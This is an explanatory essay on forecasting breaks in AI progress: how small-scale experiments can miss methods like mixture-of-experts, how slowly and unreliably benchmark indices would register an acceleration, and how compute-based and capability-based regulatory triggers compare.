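Small experiments can still miss an important method. The idea behind mixture-of-experts models dates from 1991, and a version from 2022 trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model that used the same number of operations for each piece of text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that the greatest benefits come in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. In small models, choosing which parts of the network to use for each piece of text may take more work than it saves, and the parts have less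 capacity to specialise. Forecasters who tracked the method only in small models could have seen little sign of its importance for decades.

The benefits of such methods usually appear gradually as compute increases, so developers can notice them before a full-scale run. A test at 10²³ FLOP uses about a thousandth of the compute in today's largest training runs. Companies can afford several such tests, but most academic groups can't, and a company with a promising result has good reason to keep it secret. A failure at small scale should lower a forecaster's estimate of h only slightly.

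### How soon would an index show a break?

If outsiders can't see the experiments, they have to look for a change in what released models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how quickly this would reveal an acceleration. The researchers simulated AI models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled, and benchmarks that got harder at a steady rate. They estimated each model's ability from its simulated scores, then fitted two connected straight lines to the abilities of the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

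With a moderate amount of noise in the scores, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, which grew about fourfold as noise rose from 0.5 to 4 times the moderate level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. An eightfold acceleration was not much easier to detect than a twofold one.

False alarms were common. When the researchers simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the method would detect a real doubling 90% of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the acceleration is real is

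0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.9),

or about 21%. The alarm doubles the forecaster's estimate, but it is still more likely to be false than true.

The method narrowly missed the best-known real case. In the real data up to late 2025, the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just below the researchers' twofold threshold, so a forecaster who applied the rule strictly would have reported nothing. Extending the trend in September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated the next year's best models, all of which were reasoning models.

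The simulations assume that the rate of progress changes all at once. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a real acceleration might be more gradual and need a different method. Unlike either kind of acceleration, a one-off jump would leave the slope the same before and after it. To find one, a forecaster should check whether several new models lie above the old trend line by about the same amount.

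Two indices that show a break at the same time may not be independent evidence. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the 2024 acceleration on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons may come from a shared measurement problem. People choose benchmarks partly based on what current models can do, and the size of a "point" on an index depends on the index's statistical model. Progress on work that did not influence the choice of benchmarks would be better evidence of a general break.

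Public indices also can't detect an advance until a model that uses it is released. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning method in November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. Detection adds two or three months, for a total delay of about a year. Sarma and colleagues therefore want AI companies to track how much of their research is done by AI systems, in a standard form they could share if necessary. They expect companies to resist doing this unilaterally, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

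### Compute triggers and capability triggers

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California also used 10²⁶ FLOP in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

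Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate the compute for a training run before starting it, whereas nobody can fully test a model before it is trained. Large training runs also need large data centres, which are hard to hide.

A method that needed little enough compute would avoid the thresholds. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP for human-level AI is 500 times below the EU's figure and 5,000 times below California's. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that because so many groups could then train such a system, knowing where all the giant data centres were and what they were running would help governments only marginally. Byrnes thinks the important work is happening in small experiments that researchers publish openly, and he sees almost no chance that governments will regulate those.

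Ordinary progress weakens a fixed threshold too, though more slowly. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3's developers say it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and chip-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP, but a gap that large could put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold.

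Strict limits on compute might even encourage the search for methods that need less of it. Barnett points out that researchers with little compute would have a reason to look for such methods, and for improvements that help smaller systems most. A limit could then raise h even as it slowed the main trend. Barnett still sees value in limits but thinks governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

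The alternative is to act on what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers agree in advance on observations that would make them reconsider longer timelines. Their examples include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. AI may already be close to the first, since Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in computer code.

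A test of ability could detect a low-compute method that a compute threshold would miss, but only if somebody ran the test. Large companies routinely test their models, but a small group with a few chips might not, and no law that depends on training compute would require it to. One remedy would be to test any model that performs unusually well, whatever its size. The EU's law already partly allows this, because the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

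Capability triggers also can't distinguish a jump from an advance the trend had predicted. To detect a new method, forecasters should compare models' abilities with the compute used to train them. A model that matched the best current models with a hundredth of their training compute would be strong evidence of a break from the trend, even if it set no record. The comparison has to be with current models, because ordinary efficiency gains of tenfold a year would produce the same saving over models from two years earlier. It also depends on developers disclosing how much compute they used, and on checking that the new model didn't get its ability by learning from a larger model's outputs.

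How much warning such a test gives depends on how fast AI advances after the first impressive result. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and they want forecasters to follow several indicators continuously. Byrnes thinks the step from the first impressive result to superintelligence could take as long as two years or as little as a week. An index that takes two or three months to register a change would give useful warning if that step took two years, but none if it took a week.
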